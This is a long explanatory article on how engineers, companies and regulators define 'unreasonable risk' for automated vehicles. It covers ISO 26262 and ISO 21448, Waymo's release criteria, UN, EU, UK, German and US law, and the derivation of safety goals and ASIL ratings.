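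The standard allows other rationales too, but Betschinske and colleagues know of only one, called "effectively no fleet incidents". Engineers still find the choice difficult. In *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, one participant said they used formal safety arguments but still struggled to determine what level of safety was acceptable at the top. The study found no generally effective solution.

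### Ten times safer than a human driver

In June 2026 Families for Safe Streets, an American organization of people whose relatives were killed or seriously injured in crashes, proposed a stricter line. Streetsblog USA's article on the proposal, *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026), compares the usual human benchmark to judging a new seat belt by whether it works as well as wearing none.

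The organization calls its proposal the "Gain & Guard Rule". As Families for Safe Streets' *Safety First, Always* sets it out, automated vehicles would have to meet two conditions before full-scale commercial deployment:

- **Gain:** the rates of deaths, injuries and crashes are at least ten times lower than for human driving, averaged over all the ODDs in which the vehicles may operate and weighted by how much they drive in each.
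- **Guard:** none of these rates is higher than for human driving in any single ODD.

Suppose a fleet drives 99 million miles on motorways, where human drivers would have one crash per million miles, and 1 million miles in a city centre at night, where they would have five. Human drivers would have 104 crashes in total. The fleet has 4 on the motorways and 6 in the city centre. Its total of 10 is less than a tenth of the human total, so it passes the first condition. It fails the second because it has more crashes in the city centre than human drivers would, which the overall average doesn't show.

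Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), a favourable review by a contributor to the framework, addresses the objection that such a high bar would lead to more deaths. A 2017 modelling study by RAND, an American research institute, found that releasing cars when they are only somewhat better than human drivers saves more lives over thirty years than waiting until they are 75% or 90% better. Under the framework's staged path, cars that are, for example, two or four times safer than human drivers could operate in supervised pilot projects, so people would gain some of the benefit early. How well this answers the objection depends on how large those pilots could become.

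The review also argues that the target of a tenfold reduction is realistic because one company has already reached it. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reported 94% fewer serious-injury crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human benchmarks. The first figure is a reduction of almost 17 times, well past the target, but the second is a reduction of only about 5.5 times. If the target applies to each rate separately, as its wording suggests, Waymo had not yet met it on these figures.

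The Guard condition is hard to check because fatal crashes are too rare in a small ODD to show whether a system is dangerous or merely unlucky. The review suggests judging each ODD by more frequent events instead, such as injuries, insurance claims and unlawful manoeuvres that hurt nobody. This would make the rule enforceable, although a system could have few minor crashes and still be unusually likely to cause deaths.

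According to a student's notes on Koopman's 2023 talk, he said automated vehicles should be 100 times better than human drivers, with one factor of ten to cover uncertainty about their performance and another because the risk may shift to different people.

### Each hazard or the total

All of these rationales can apply to a single hazard or to the whole vehicle, and the result can be completely different.

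Suppose an engineer finds a hazard that would cause 0.02 deaths per 100 million miles, or one death in five billion miles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, put the rate for human driving at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*) and estimated it at 1.02 for the first half of 2026 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*). The hazard would cause deaths at about a fiftieth of the human rate, so the engineer might well accept it.

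But if the car has 100 such hazards, its total is

100 × 0.02 = 2 deaths per 100 million miles,

almost twice the latest human rate. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025, and about 36,640 people died. Cars with this total would have killed about 67,000 people over the same distance, even though each hazard had passed its own review. To get below 1.02, the 100 hazards would have to average about 0.01 each. A tenfold improvement on human driving would require about 0.001 each.

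ISO 26262 lets carmakers check hazards one by one without adding up their risks, a step UL 4600 strongly recommends. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how one could calculate the total by scenario, using the usual sum of probability times consequences over every situation in the ODD, weighted by how often the car meets each one.

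ISO 21448 also mostly works one item at a time. Betschinske and colleagues note that the developer has to repeat the steps for each hazardous behaviour. In their example, taken from the standard, an automatic emergency brake sometimes brakes for no reason, and a car behind may hit the braking car. The developer divides the total distance that vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. If people drove a trillion miles and had 500,000 such collisions, there would be one every two million miles, and the system would have to brake needlessly less often than that. This limit is cautious because most needless braking does not end in a collision, and the developer can tighten it with a safety factor.

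Limits of this kind might together allow too much risk if several hazardous behaviours use the same share of human crashes, instead of each having its own. For example, a car that brakes for no reason and also stops abruptly in its lane could meet the rear-end limit for each behaviour but exceed it for the two combined. One solution is to set a limit for the whole vehicle first and divide it among the hazards.

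A limit on the total is not enough either. If one software defect caused 0.9 deaths per 100 million miles and 99 other hazards caused 0.001 each, the total would be just under 1.0, slightly better than human drivers. But few people would call the risk reasonable when a single defect that engineers could fix causes nine in ten of the deaths.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo has published the most detailed account of how a company decides that no unreasonable risk remains. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, argues for judging a vehicle by both its overall crash statistics and its behaviour in single events, and sets out twelve acceptance criteria.

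| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analyzed the hazards and put the resulting safety requirements into effect |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much damage it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests for each requirement, and the risk from any it does not pass |
| Collision avoidance testing | How well it avoids collisions that other road users provoke, against a reference such as a model of an attentive human driver |
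| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slow driving, including delays to other vehicles |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
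| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by their worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Individual risks that remain above "very low" after engineers have acted on them |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars already in service |

Some of these criteria measure how the car performs, and others measure whether the company has finished its work. The list covers much more than the malfunctions that ISO 26262 addresses. A robotaxi that stops in a narrow street and blocks a fire engine would count under "impeded progress", although that criterion refers to delays to other vehicles in general, not to emergency vehicles specifically.

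At Waymo, each criterion has an owner, an expert who proposes a target before the review and then reports on how the new release performed. A steering committee of senior managers reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board approves both the targets and the release.

The board also decides how the release will happen. It can leave dense fog out of the ODD, introduce the software gradually, set a maximum mileage for the fleet and divide those miles between cities. The mileage limit reduces the total harm but not the risk per mile. If Waymo predicted one collision of some kind per million miles, a limit of two million miles would keep the expected number at two.

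No criterion automatically outranks the others. Favarò and colleagues write that a single failing indicator seldom shows that the risk is unreasonable, though a single event has been enough to block a deployment in the past. They do not combine the risks into one figure, because they think risks this different cannot yet be fully totalled. The predicted collision rate is a partial total, but the board has to use its judgement to weigh it against stranded cars, security holes and overdue analyses.

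This may well be better than a single number that leaves out half the risks, but it makes the decision hard for anyone else to check. The paper contains no targets. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators will have to agree on what to measure, and then on minimum benchmarks. Until then Waymo sets its own benchmarks, and the separate reviewer who checks its safety case also works for the company. Favarò and colleagues also say that the twelve criteria are not meant to be sufficient, since they depend on processes and tools that the paper does not cover.

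### Koopman's objection: non-toxic is not nutritious

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) calls absence of unreasonable risk "the current definition of safety across both industry and regulation". Koopman thinks this definition is too weak for the public to accept. He compares it to the non-toxic label on a child's crayons, which does not mean the crayons are food.

Koopman bases his argument on how recalls work. A regulator identifies a specific fault, such as a steering wheel that falls off or a robotaxi that drives into flood water, and the manufacturer fixes it. A model that crashes more than others is not normally recalled if nobody can find the reason. In his view, even the most dangerous car on the road therefore counts as free of unreasonable risk if nobody can identify a pattern in its crashes.

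Koopman illustrates this with a city in which every car drives as well as an average licensed 18-year-old. The cars react quickly but have poor judgement. They miss subtle signs of danger and do little to avoid risky situations, but they have no particular defect that an engineer could repair. Society tolerates human drivers like this because they are a small minority, they mature within a few years, and more experienced drivers often compensate for their mistakes. None of these reasons would apply in a city full of such cars. If 18-year-olds had three times the average death rate, a figure chosen for illustration, a city with 50 road deaths a year could expect about 150. Koopman says that the criterion of absence of unreasonable risk would not address this outcome.

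Whether he is right depends on which of three meanings the phrase has.

| Sense | No unreasonable risk remains if | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Recall sense (Koopman's reading of regulatory practice) | The car has no identifiable defect or pattern of losses that would lead to a recall | A regulator, usually after the car is on the road |
| ISO sense (the text of ISO 26262) | The car poses no risk that society's valid moral concepts make unacceptable in the context | Nobody named; in practice the manufacturer first |
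| Release sense (Waymo) | The remaining risk is in line with the company's targets, judged on twelve criteria together | The company's Safety Board, before release |

The objection holds for the recall sense of unreasonable risk, because the absence of such risk neither guarantees a positive risk balance nor follows from one. A car can have no defect worth a recall and still be less safe than human drivers, and a car with excellent crash statistics can still have a serious defect.

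The ISO definition of unreasonable risk is wider, because it does not mention defects or recalls. Most societies would presumably refuse to accept three times as many road deaths, so the risk in the city of 18-year-olds would be unreasonable under that definition. But the rest of ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctions, and these cars, like the robotaxi that blocked the fire engine, do not malfunction. ISO 21448 does cover poor judgement, as a limit of the system's abilities, but an engineer who checked each type of misjudgement separately could find every one tolerable, as with the 100 hazards above. Koopman aimed his example at recalls, but it also shows a weakness in how engineers apply the ISO definition.

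Waymo uses the phrase even more broadly. The city's cars would have to pass a comparison with human collision rates and another with a reference driver, so a reviewer could reject them without finding a specific defect. Koopman's complaint that the phrase leaves out the overall crash rate does not apply to this process. However, the result depends on the benchmark. The same cars might pass if a company set a generous target or compared them with an average that included many inexperienced drivers, and people outside the company would have no way to tell.

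## What regulators mean by unreasonable risk

A company that sets its own benchmark can set it too low, so the legal requirements matter. Laws on automated vehicles also use the phrase "unreasonable risk", and American law used it in 1966, decades before ISO 26262. But lawmakers rarely rely on "valid societal moral concepts" to decide which risks are unreasonable, as ISO 26262 does. European rules mostly compare the vehicle with a good human driver, while American regulators look for defects.

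### The United Nations rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules apply far beyond Europe, announced two new regulations on automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries with type approval, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is also for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, Regulation No. 185 covers buses and lorries as well as cars.

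Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on 30 July, and unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. The global regulation has no common starting date. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country should begin the process of adopting some or all of it, and a country that cannot do so gives the UN its reasons. Under either regulation, national authorities still decide whether a vehicle may go on the road, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

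Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organization, identified two general requirements in the draft of the global regulation. The system must be "free from unreasonable safety risks", and it must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The first is the engineers' criterion, and the second is a benchmark for it. However, the British Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) quotes a sentence from Regulation 185 that introduces the human comparison only "as a general concept". Somebody therefore has to turn it into a test that a car can pass or fail.

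In practice the manufacturer will do this. A July 2026 proposal for the official guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes, would let manufacturers choose their method as long as they explain it and allow for differences between countries. A manufacturer could compare its system with a reference driver or show that the system behaves as a good driver would. The proposal does not rank these approaches.

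The choice of test can change whether a car passes. Suppose a parked bus hides part of a pedestrian crossing. A company using a reference driver might simulate 10,000 approaches and pass its car because it hits three pedestrians where the reference driver hits five. A company that looks at behaviour would check whether the car slows down because of the bus. A car that never slows down but brakes extremely quickly could pass the first test and fail the second.

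### The safety case and the absolute clauses

Under the draft regulation, the manufacturer submits a safety case made of claims, arguments and evidence. The regulation sets no single performance figure that every vehicle must reach, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. For example, the manufacturer might claim that the car stops for pedestrians throughout its ODD, argue that its tests cover the situations that matter, and provide results from simulation, test tracks and public roads as evidence. The authority assesses this case and the company's safety management, and may run its own tests.

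The draft also calls for an independent reviewer. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, complains that the draft does not specify whether this person must come from outside the company, and it wants internal reviewers to qualify. Consumer Reports wants an independent assessment of safety claims because otherwise the manufacturer alone would decide whether its car is safe enough. The Alliance would accept Waymo's release process, in which an employee reviews the safety case, but Consumer Reports probably would not.

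Some clauses in the draft do not mention reasonableness. The system's driving "shall not cause collisions", and the system "shall comply with traffic rules". The first clause allows for collisions that the system did not cause, such as when another driver hits a robotaxi from behind. But a robotaxi that skids on invisible ice into a parked car has arguably violated it, even if a good driver would have skidded too. The Alliance argues that no driving system can meet such a requirement, given blocked sensors, unpredictable road users and the physics of stopping.

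The Alliance would replace these clauses with the absence of unreasonable risk. For now, it would also use that standard instead of the human benchmark, because nobody can yet measure how safe a competent and careful driver is. That is a fair objection, but "unreasonable risk" with no benchmark is even harder to measure, and manufacturers would again largely judge their own cars.

The same difficulty arises when manufacturers have to report problems with vehicles in service. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE proposed in May that a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it poses an unreasonable risk within the ODD. This would spare manufacturers from treating every small lapse as a danger, but it is circular because the test relies on the term it is meant to define. The rules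 may become more precise, as the UNECE working group expects at least two rounds of amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the final drafts are due by January 2029.

### The competently driven car in older UN and EU rules

Two older texts define the phrase explicitly: UN Regulation 157, which covers level 3 systems, and EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers level 4. Nolte and colleagues quote the regulations' shared definition, under which risk is unreasonable if the "overall level of risk" to vehicle occupants and other road users is higher than in "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Regulation 157 also mentions risk to the driver, since a level 3 car has one.

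The word "overall" makes this a limit on total risk, so the car whose 100 hazards are each tolerable alone would exceed it. A car with a single fault that engineers could easily fix would still meet the limit if its total risk were low enough.

Neither text defines risk, so it is unclear what belongs in the total. The EU regulation gives accident statistics as an example and ties the comparison to the system's ODD. Regulation 157 does not mention the ODD at this point. This omission matters because motorways have far fewer deaths per mile than other roads, so a motorway system compared with good driving on all roads would have an easy benchmark.

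The definition also counts only risk to vehicle occupants and other road users. If a robotaxi stops in the way of a fire engine, the definition leaves out the added risk to people in the burning house. The stop could still break the EU regulation's separate requirements to obey traffic rules and adapt to the surrounding traffic, but it would not make the risk "unreasonable".

The choice of driver model makes a large difference. In the models that accompany Regulation 157, the driver either does nothing or brakes fully after noticing a danger. Suppose a car is travelling at 60 km/h on a motorway when the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary vehicle 30 metres away. With braking at 7 m/s², the stopping distances are roughly as follows.

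| Driver | Speed | Reaction time | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model driver | 60 km/h | 1 second | 37 metres |
| Fast automated system | 60 km/h | 0.3 seconds | 25 metres |
| Cautious human | 40 km/h | 1 second | 20 metres |

The model driver crashes, so the collision counts as unpreventable for a human. Because Regulation 157 concerns collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", an automated car that reacted no faster than the model driver could hit the stationary vehicle and still meet this standard. But a cautious human would have slowed down because the view ahead was blocked, and would have stopped in time. The model accounts for a driver's competence in an emergency, but not for the caution that would have prevented it.

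Nolte and colleagues also noticed a slip in the EU text. Regulation 157, like ISO 26262, limits functional safety to malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, but the EU text omits that limit. Read literally, it would make a burst brake pipe a functional safety issue.

### The careful and competent driver in Britain

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle drives safely if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard", and legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. The Act requires the transport secretary to set out the details in a statement of safety principles, with the aim that automated vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and that Britain's roads will be safer with them than without them.

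A fleet can meet one of these aims and miss the other. Suppose average drivers cause 1.0 deaths per 100 million miles and careful, competent drivers cause 0.5. A fleet that causes 0.8 would make the roads safer if it replaced average drivers, but it would miss the first aim. A fleet that causes 0.4 would meet the first aim, but it could still make the roads more dangerous if most of its passengers would otherwise have taken the bus.

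When a British court decides whether someone drove carelessly or dangerously, it compares what the driver did with what a careful and competent driver would have done. It judges that piece of driving, not the driver's crash rate. Regulators of automated vehicles have borrowed the phrase "careful and competent" and sometimes apply it to the total risk of a fleet, which is a different kind of judgement. The public seems to prefer the original use. In government workshops, people described careful and competent driving by how someone behaves, and rarely in statistics.

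The Department for Transport proposed in June 2026 that automated vehicles should be as safe as careful and competent drivers, although the Act also allows a higher standard. The department considers this stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or tired. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought it too low for a machine. The department answered that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that going beyond the UN rules would delay vehicles that could save lives.

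The argument about delay is reasonable, but the one about definitions is weak. Workshop participants often found "careful and competent" ambiguous too, and many respondents to an earlier consultation had asked what it meant for an automated vehicle. A higher standard is also not hard to state, as Families for Safe Streets showed by requiring rates ten times lower than those of human drivers.

The draft contains ten principles, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) groups them into five themes: vehicle control, noticing and reacting to hazards, traffic rules, interaction with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government plans to bring a final statement to Parliament in 2027. Until then, there is no approved explanation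 of how to apply the Act's benchmark.

### Absolute and relative safety in German law

Germany allowed level 4 vehicles in 2021, before the EU regulation existed, and issued detailed rules for them the next year in an ordinance called the AFGBV. Nolte and colleagues found that it mixes absolute and relative notions of safety.

Section 6 uses the absolute notion. An authority must revoke a permit if it becomes apparent that the authority cannot rule out "hazards to the life and limb of persons". An authority that took this literally would have to revoke every permit. Section 9, on the approval of an ODD, applies a relative test of whether the vehicle significantly endangers people beyond the general risk typical of local traffic. A third passage, on test cases, requires evidence that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones, so a fleet exactly as safe as local drivers would satisfy section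 9 but not this requirement.

Section 14 is relevant to the robotaxi that stopped in front of the fire engine. It requires someone to remove a vehicle from the road immediately if the vehicle, in its minimal risk condition, creates a hazard to road safety or traffic flow. German law therefore addresses a problem that ISO 26262 misses. But Nolte and colleagues call the clause contradictory, because a state of minimal risk always leaves some risk. A developer cannot guarantee that a stopped car will never be in anyone's way.

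The ordinance also relies on ISO 26262 where the standard does not fit. At junctions, the vehicle's planned path must keep it more than three seconds from a collision with other traffic. A manufacturer that wants to deviate from this rule needs a systematic safety evaluation, and the ordinance accepts ISO 26262 guidelines for that evaluation. But pulling out too close to another car is usually a misjudgement by a system that works as built, which ISO 21448 covers. A manufacturer could therefore follow ISO 26262 carefully without analyzing such misjudgements.

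Nolte and colleagues conclude that these contradictions create legal uncertainty that only regulators or courts can remove. The new UN rules may create the same uncertainty, since the draft also combined an absolute ban on causing collisions with a relative general standard.

### The American search for defects

The US Motor Vehicle Safety Act defines motor vehicle safety as performance that protects the public against "unreasonable risk of accidents" due to a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and against unreasonable risk of death or injury in an accident. The Act does not mention a human driver or any other benchmark.

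A manufacturer in the United States certifies that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA mostly acts after they are on the road. It can act when a vehicle breaks a standard or has a safety defect. No federal standard measures how well an automated system drives, and the Alliance quotes NHTSA acknowledging that the data, methods and metrics for such standards "do not yet exist". NHTSA can therefore act on the driving itself only when there is a safety defect.

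To find defects, NHTSA investigators search complaints and crash reports for patterns, such as the same part breaking or the same mistake in the same situation. In 1975 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about broken General Motors truck wheels, that a vehicle has a defect if it suffers a "significant number of failures" in normal operation. Whether the number is significant depends on the part, how often comparable parts fail and how important the part is for safe driving. The failures do not have to affect a large percentage of the vehicles, and the government can act before anyone dies.

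Two invented car models, each with 100,000 cars on the road, illustrate Koopman's complaint about recalls. In the first, the steering has locked in 40 cars at low speed and nobody was hurt. In the second, 30 people die each year, twice as many as in similar models, but the crashes have nothing in common. NHTSA would very likely seek a recall of the first model but would have trouble doing so for the second, which is far more dangerous.

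This division made sense when a person drove the car. Crashes with no common mechanical cause were probably caused by the drivers, and the states deal with drivers through licences and traffic courts. An automated driving system is the driver, so the division no longer works. Consumer Reports therefore wants regulators to assess the system as a driver, against standards they can enforce.

The American approach still has advantages. A defect can exist without a broken part, as the recall after the crashes with parked emergency vehicles showed. A company also cannot defend a specific dangerous behaviour by showing that its cars are safer than human drivers overall. The UN definition of "overall" risk does not by itself rule out that defence.

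### What a manufacturer admits by filing a recall

A manufacturer must notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that its vehicles have a safety-related defect. Because the Act defines safety in terms of unreasonable risk, filing the notice means that the company has concluded in good faith that the vehicles posed such a risk. Companies often call their recalls voluntary when NHTSA did not order them, but the letter to owners must still state that the company has decided a safety defect exists, and federal rules forbid the company from denying it elsewhere in the letter. A company that considers the defect trivial can ask NHTSA to exempt it from the recall.

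A company making this admission does not concede that the defect caused any particular crash, which an injured person would still have to prove. It also does not concede that the car is worse than other cars or a human driver, so a company such as Waymo can have both recalls and a low crash rate. The admission covers only the vehicles as they were before the repair. For an automated vehicle, the repair is often a software update, after which the law treats the defect as gone, though testing is still needed to determine whether the update works.

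### American rules in 2026

US law does compare total safety in one place. Federal standards assume a driver in many ways, so a manufacturer may need an exemption to sell a car without a steering wheel or pedals. One ground for an exemption, according to a 2026 notice in the Federal Register, is that the vehicle has an "overall safety level at least equal" to that of vehicles that meet the standards. This compares the vehicle with other vehicles, not explicitly with careful drivers. Applicants with automated vehicles have typically relied on this ground or on one of two others.

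NHTSA also moved in 2026 to renew the order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. These reports are useful for finding patterns, but Consumer Reports points out that crash counts alone are a poor measure of a system's safety, and wants companies to report miles driven as well. A fleet with 10 crashes in 5 million miles has crashed four times as often per mile as a fleet with 50 crashes in 100 million miles.

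The global regulation could eventually bring the standard of a competent and careful driver into American law. NHTSA asked for comments on the draft in January 2026, but it would have to write and adopt its own rule before the standard applied in the United States. The Alliance argues that a review before release is foreign to the American system and that NHTSA currently lacks the legal authority to require one.

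### The legal definitions compared

| Text | Benchmark | Per hazard or total | Harm that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | At least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as a general concept | Both: overall level of safety, plus requirements for specific behaviour in the 2026 draft | Mainly collisions; the draft also has rules on priority vehicles, traffic law and traffic flow |
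| UN Regulation 157 (level 3) | A competently and carefully driven manual vehicle | Total | Risk to the driver, occupants and other road users; type of harm left open |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 (level 4) | The same, within the system's ODD | Total | By implication, death and injury among occupants and other road users |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Careful and competent human drivers, and safer roads overall | Total, with principles about behaviour still in draft | By implication, death and injury, traffic offences and inconvenience to the public |
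| German AFGBV | Inconsistent: no hazard, no more than typical local risk, or safer than human drivers | Both | Death and injury, disruption of traffic flow; the road traffic act adds breaches of traffic law |
| US Motor Vehicle Safety Act | None for defects; vehicles that meet the standards, for one type of exemption | Per defect; total for that exemption | Accidents, death and injury |

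## Safety goals and how they are derived

A benchmark such as "a competent and careful human driver" is too general for an engineer to design brakes from. ISO 26262 uses safety goals to turn the idea of unreasonable risk into something that engineers can build and test. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes a safety goal as a top-level safety requirement for the whole vehicle, from which engineers derive all the more detailed safety requirements. Engineers write the goals at the end of a procedure called hazard analysis and risk assessment, which also gives each goal its ASIL, from A (least strict) to D (strictest).

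For NHTSA, Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) applied the procedure to the brakes of an ordinary car with a human driver in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*. They identified nine hazards and derived eight safety goals and 198 functional safety requirements, which are more detailed demands on the braking system and its parts.

### What a safety goal looks like

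Engineers can easily confuse a safety goal with the statements that come before and after it. For unintended braking in a car, the statements might read as follows.

| Statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car brakes although nobody has requested it |
| Safety goal | The car shall not brake more than 2 m/s² harder than the driver or another vehicle system has requested |
| Functional safety requirement | The brake controller shall detect a wrong braking command and switch off electronic braking within 200 milliseconds |
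| Design choice | A second processor recalculates every braking command |

The safety goal in the table is well formed. It describes what the whole car does, a test driver could check it with an accelerometer, and it leaves engineers free to choose how to achieve it. "The brake controller shall have two processors" would be a badly formed goal. If both processors run the same faulty software, the car can meet this goal and still brake for no reason. The goal also rules out a design with one processor and a better safeguard.

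Becker and colleagues state their own safety goal as "Prevent unintended vehicle deceleration under all vehicle operating conditions." This has the right form but gives no threshold, even though a car slows a little whenever the driver lifts off the accelerator. They add that some manufacturers set a threshold of 0.2 g, about 2 m/s².

One safety goal can cover several hazards. Becker and colleagues listed "insufficient deceleration" and "loss of longitudinal motion control" as separate hazards, then wrote one goal for both because they considered the second an extreme case of the first. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) quotes the rule that engineers may combine similar goals, but the combined goal takes the highest ASIL of any of them.

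A single hazard can also need several goals. In a dissertation on electromechanical brakes, Schrade found that the system must guarantee gentle braking at ASIL D, while hard braking generally gets a lower ASIL. Drivers presumably need gentle braking on every trip and full braking only in rare emergencies. The hazard of weak brakes therefore leads to a strict goal that the car can always slow down and a less strict goal that it can brake at full power.

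### From the item to the hazardous event

The procedure starts by defining the item. For Becker and colleagues, the item is the hydraulic braking system, including the electronics for antilock braking, traction control and stability control, but not the steering or the engine. The engineers analyze the item without its built-in safety mechanisms, because otherwise they could assume that a monitor catches every fault and find no hazards.

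Next they list the malfunctions. One way is to take each command the system can give and ask what happens if it is given when nobody needs it, is not given when needed, or is too strong, too weak, too early, too late, too long or too short. Becker and colleagues found 159 unsafe commands this way, many of which make the car behave in the same way. For example, the controller may raise the brake pressure at all four wheels when neither the driver nor any other system has requested braking, which creates the hazard of unintended deceleration.

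The engineers then combine each hazard with driving situations. Becker and colleagues built 201 situations from six variables: speed, road surface, road geometry, manoeuvre, traffic and whether pedestrians are present. They left out combinations that cannot occur, such as driving through a car park at more than 130 km/h.

Suppose a car is travelling at 120 km/h on a dry motorway in dense traffic, with another car 33 metres behind it, a gap of one second. The controller suddenly commands hard braking at 8 m/s². The hazardous event is hard braking in this situation, and the likely harm is a rear-end collision.

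### Severity, exposure and controllability

Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales. The frequencies and percentages below are from the first edition of ISO 26262, as quoted by Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
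| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people can usually avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year for most drivers | At least 90% can usually avoid it |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Once a month or more for an average driver | Fewer than 90% can usually avoid it |
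| 4 | – | Almost every drive | – |

In the motorway example, severity depends on how hard the car behind hits the car in front. If its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, it will hit the car in front at a relative speed of 12 m/s (43 km/h). If the vehicle behind is a lorry, the impact will probably be worse. People could die, so a cautious engineer chooses S3.

Exposure depends on the driving situation, not on how often the brakes fail. Even if the controller gave a wrong command only once in a million years, exposure would be high, because people often drive on motorways in traffic. Becker and colleagues also use a share of driving time and rate a situation E4 if it takes up more than 10%, so the example gets E4.

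Controllability covers everyone who could prevent the harm, including people outside the car. The driver of the braking car can do little, because they are not pressing the brake pedal and so cannot release the brakes by lifting their foot. The driver behind needs a gap of at least 50 metres, the distance a car covers in 1.5 seconds at that speed. In dense traffic, probably far more than one driver in ten follows more closely than that, so the rating is C3. Having no driver in the car changes this rating more than it changes severity or exposure.

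The standard has a table that converts the three ratings into an ASIL. Schildbach's shortcut of adding up their digits gives the same results. If any rating is 0, the event gets no ASIL.

| Sum of S, E and C | Result | Number of the 36 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D | 1 |
| 9 | ASIL C | 3 |
| 8 | ASIL B | 6 |
| 7 | ASIL A | 8 |
| 6 or less | Quality management (QM) | 18 |

QM means that the carmaker's ordinary quality procedures are enough. The motorway example scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which is ASIL D. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives ASIL D as the typical result for an airbag that goes off by itself and ASIL A for the failure of the rear lights on both sides.

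A deadly event can still get a low ASIL. For a malfunction that makes the car swerve during an evasive manoeuvre at high speed, Becker and colleagues chose S3 for severity and C3 for controllability, but E2 for exposure because drivers rarely make such manoeuvres. These ratings add up to 8, which gives ASIL B.

When a hazard gets different ASILs in different situations, the highest one applies. Becker and colleagues rated unintended deceleration ASIL D overall, so at least one situation must have received the maximum rating on all three scales.

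### The goal, the safe state and the time allowed

In the motorway example, the engineers can write the goal from the table above, that the car shall not brake more than 2 m/s² harder than requested, and assign it ASIL D. The threshold is reasonable because most drivers behind could easily avoid a crash. If the car brakes at 2 m/s² and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by only about two metres in that time and the speed difference reaches 11 km/h.

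A limit on deceleration alone may not be enough, though. In 2022 NHTSA began investigating about 695,000 Teslas that slowed down unexpectedly while using driver-assistance features. According to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026), drivers reported losing 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) at highway speeds with no vehicle ahead. A car that braked at just under 2 m/s² for four and a half seconds would lose 32 km/h without violating the goal. The engineers could therefore also limit the total loss of speed.

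The case also suggests that some unintended braking deserves a lower rating than the motorway example. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2026 because of a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers". Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) adds that the braking generally did not create a significant risk of rear-end collisions, and that incidents fell from 45 in 2024 to three in the first half of 2026 after software updates. If the software worked as built but misjudged an empty road, the braking falls under ISO 21448, not ISO 26262.

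Each goal also needs a safe state if one exists, meaning an operating mode without unreasonable risk that the system enters when it detects a fault. Becker and colleagues list six possible safe states for the brakes. In the one for a brake controller fault, the car warns the driver and switches off all the electronic braking functions, leaving only the hydraulic brakes, which work mechanically from the pedal. This safe state depends on a driver who can press the pedal.

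Switching off the electronics to reach the safe state also switches off stability control, so the driver has less help in a skid. Becker and colleagues think this may still be better than leaving on a faulty system that could cause a skid. A driver who knows about the fault may also drive more carefully.

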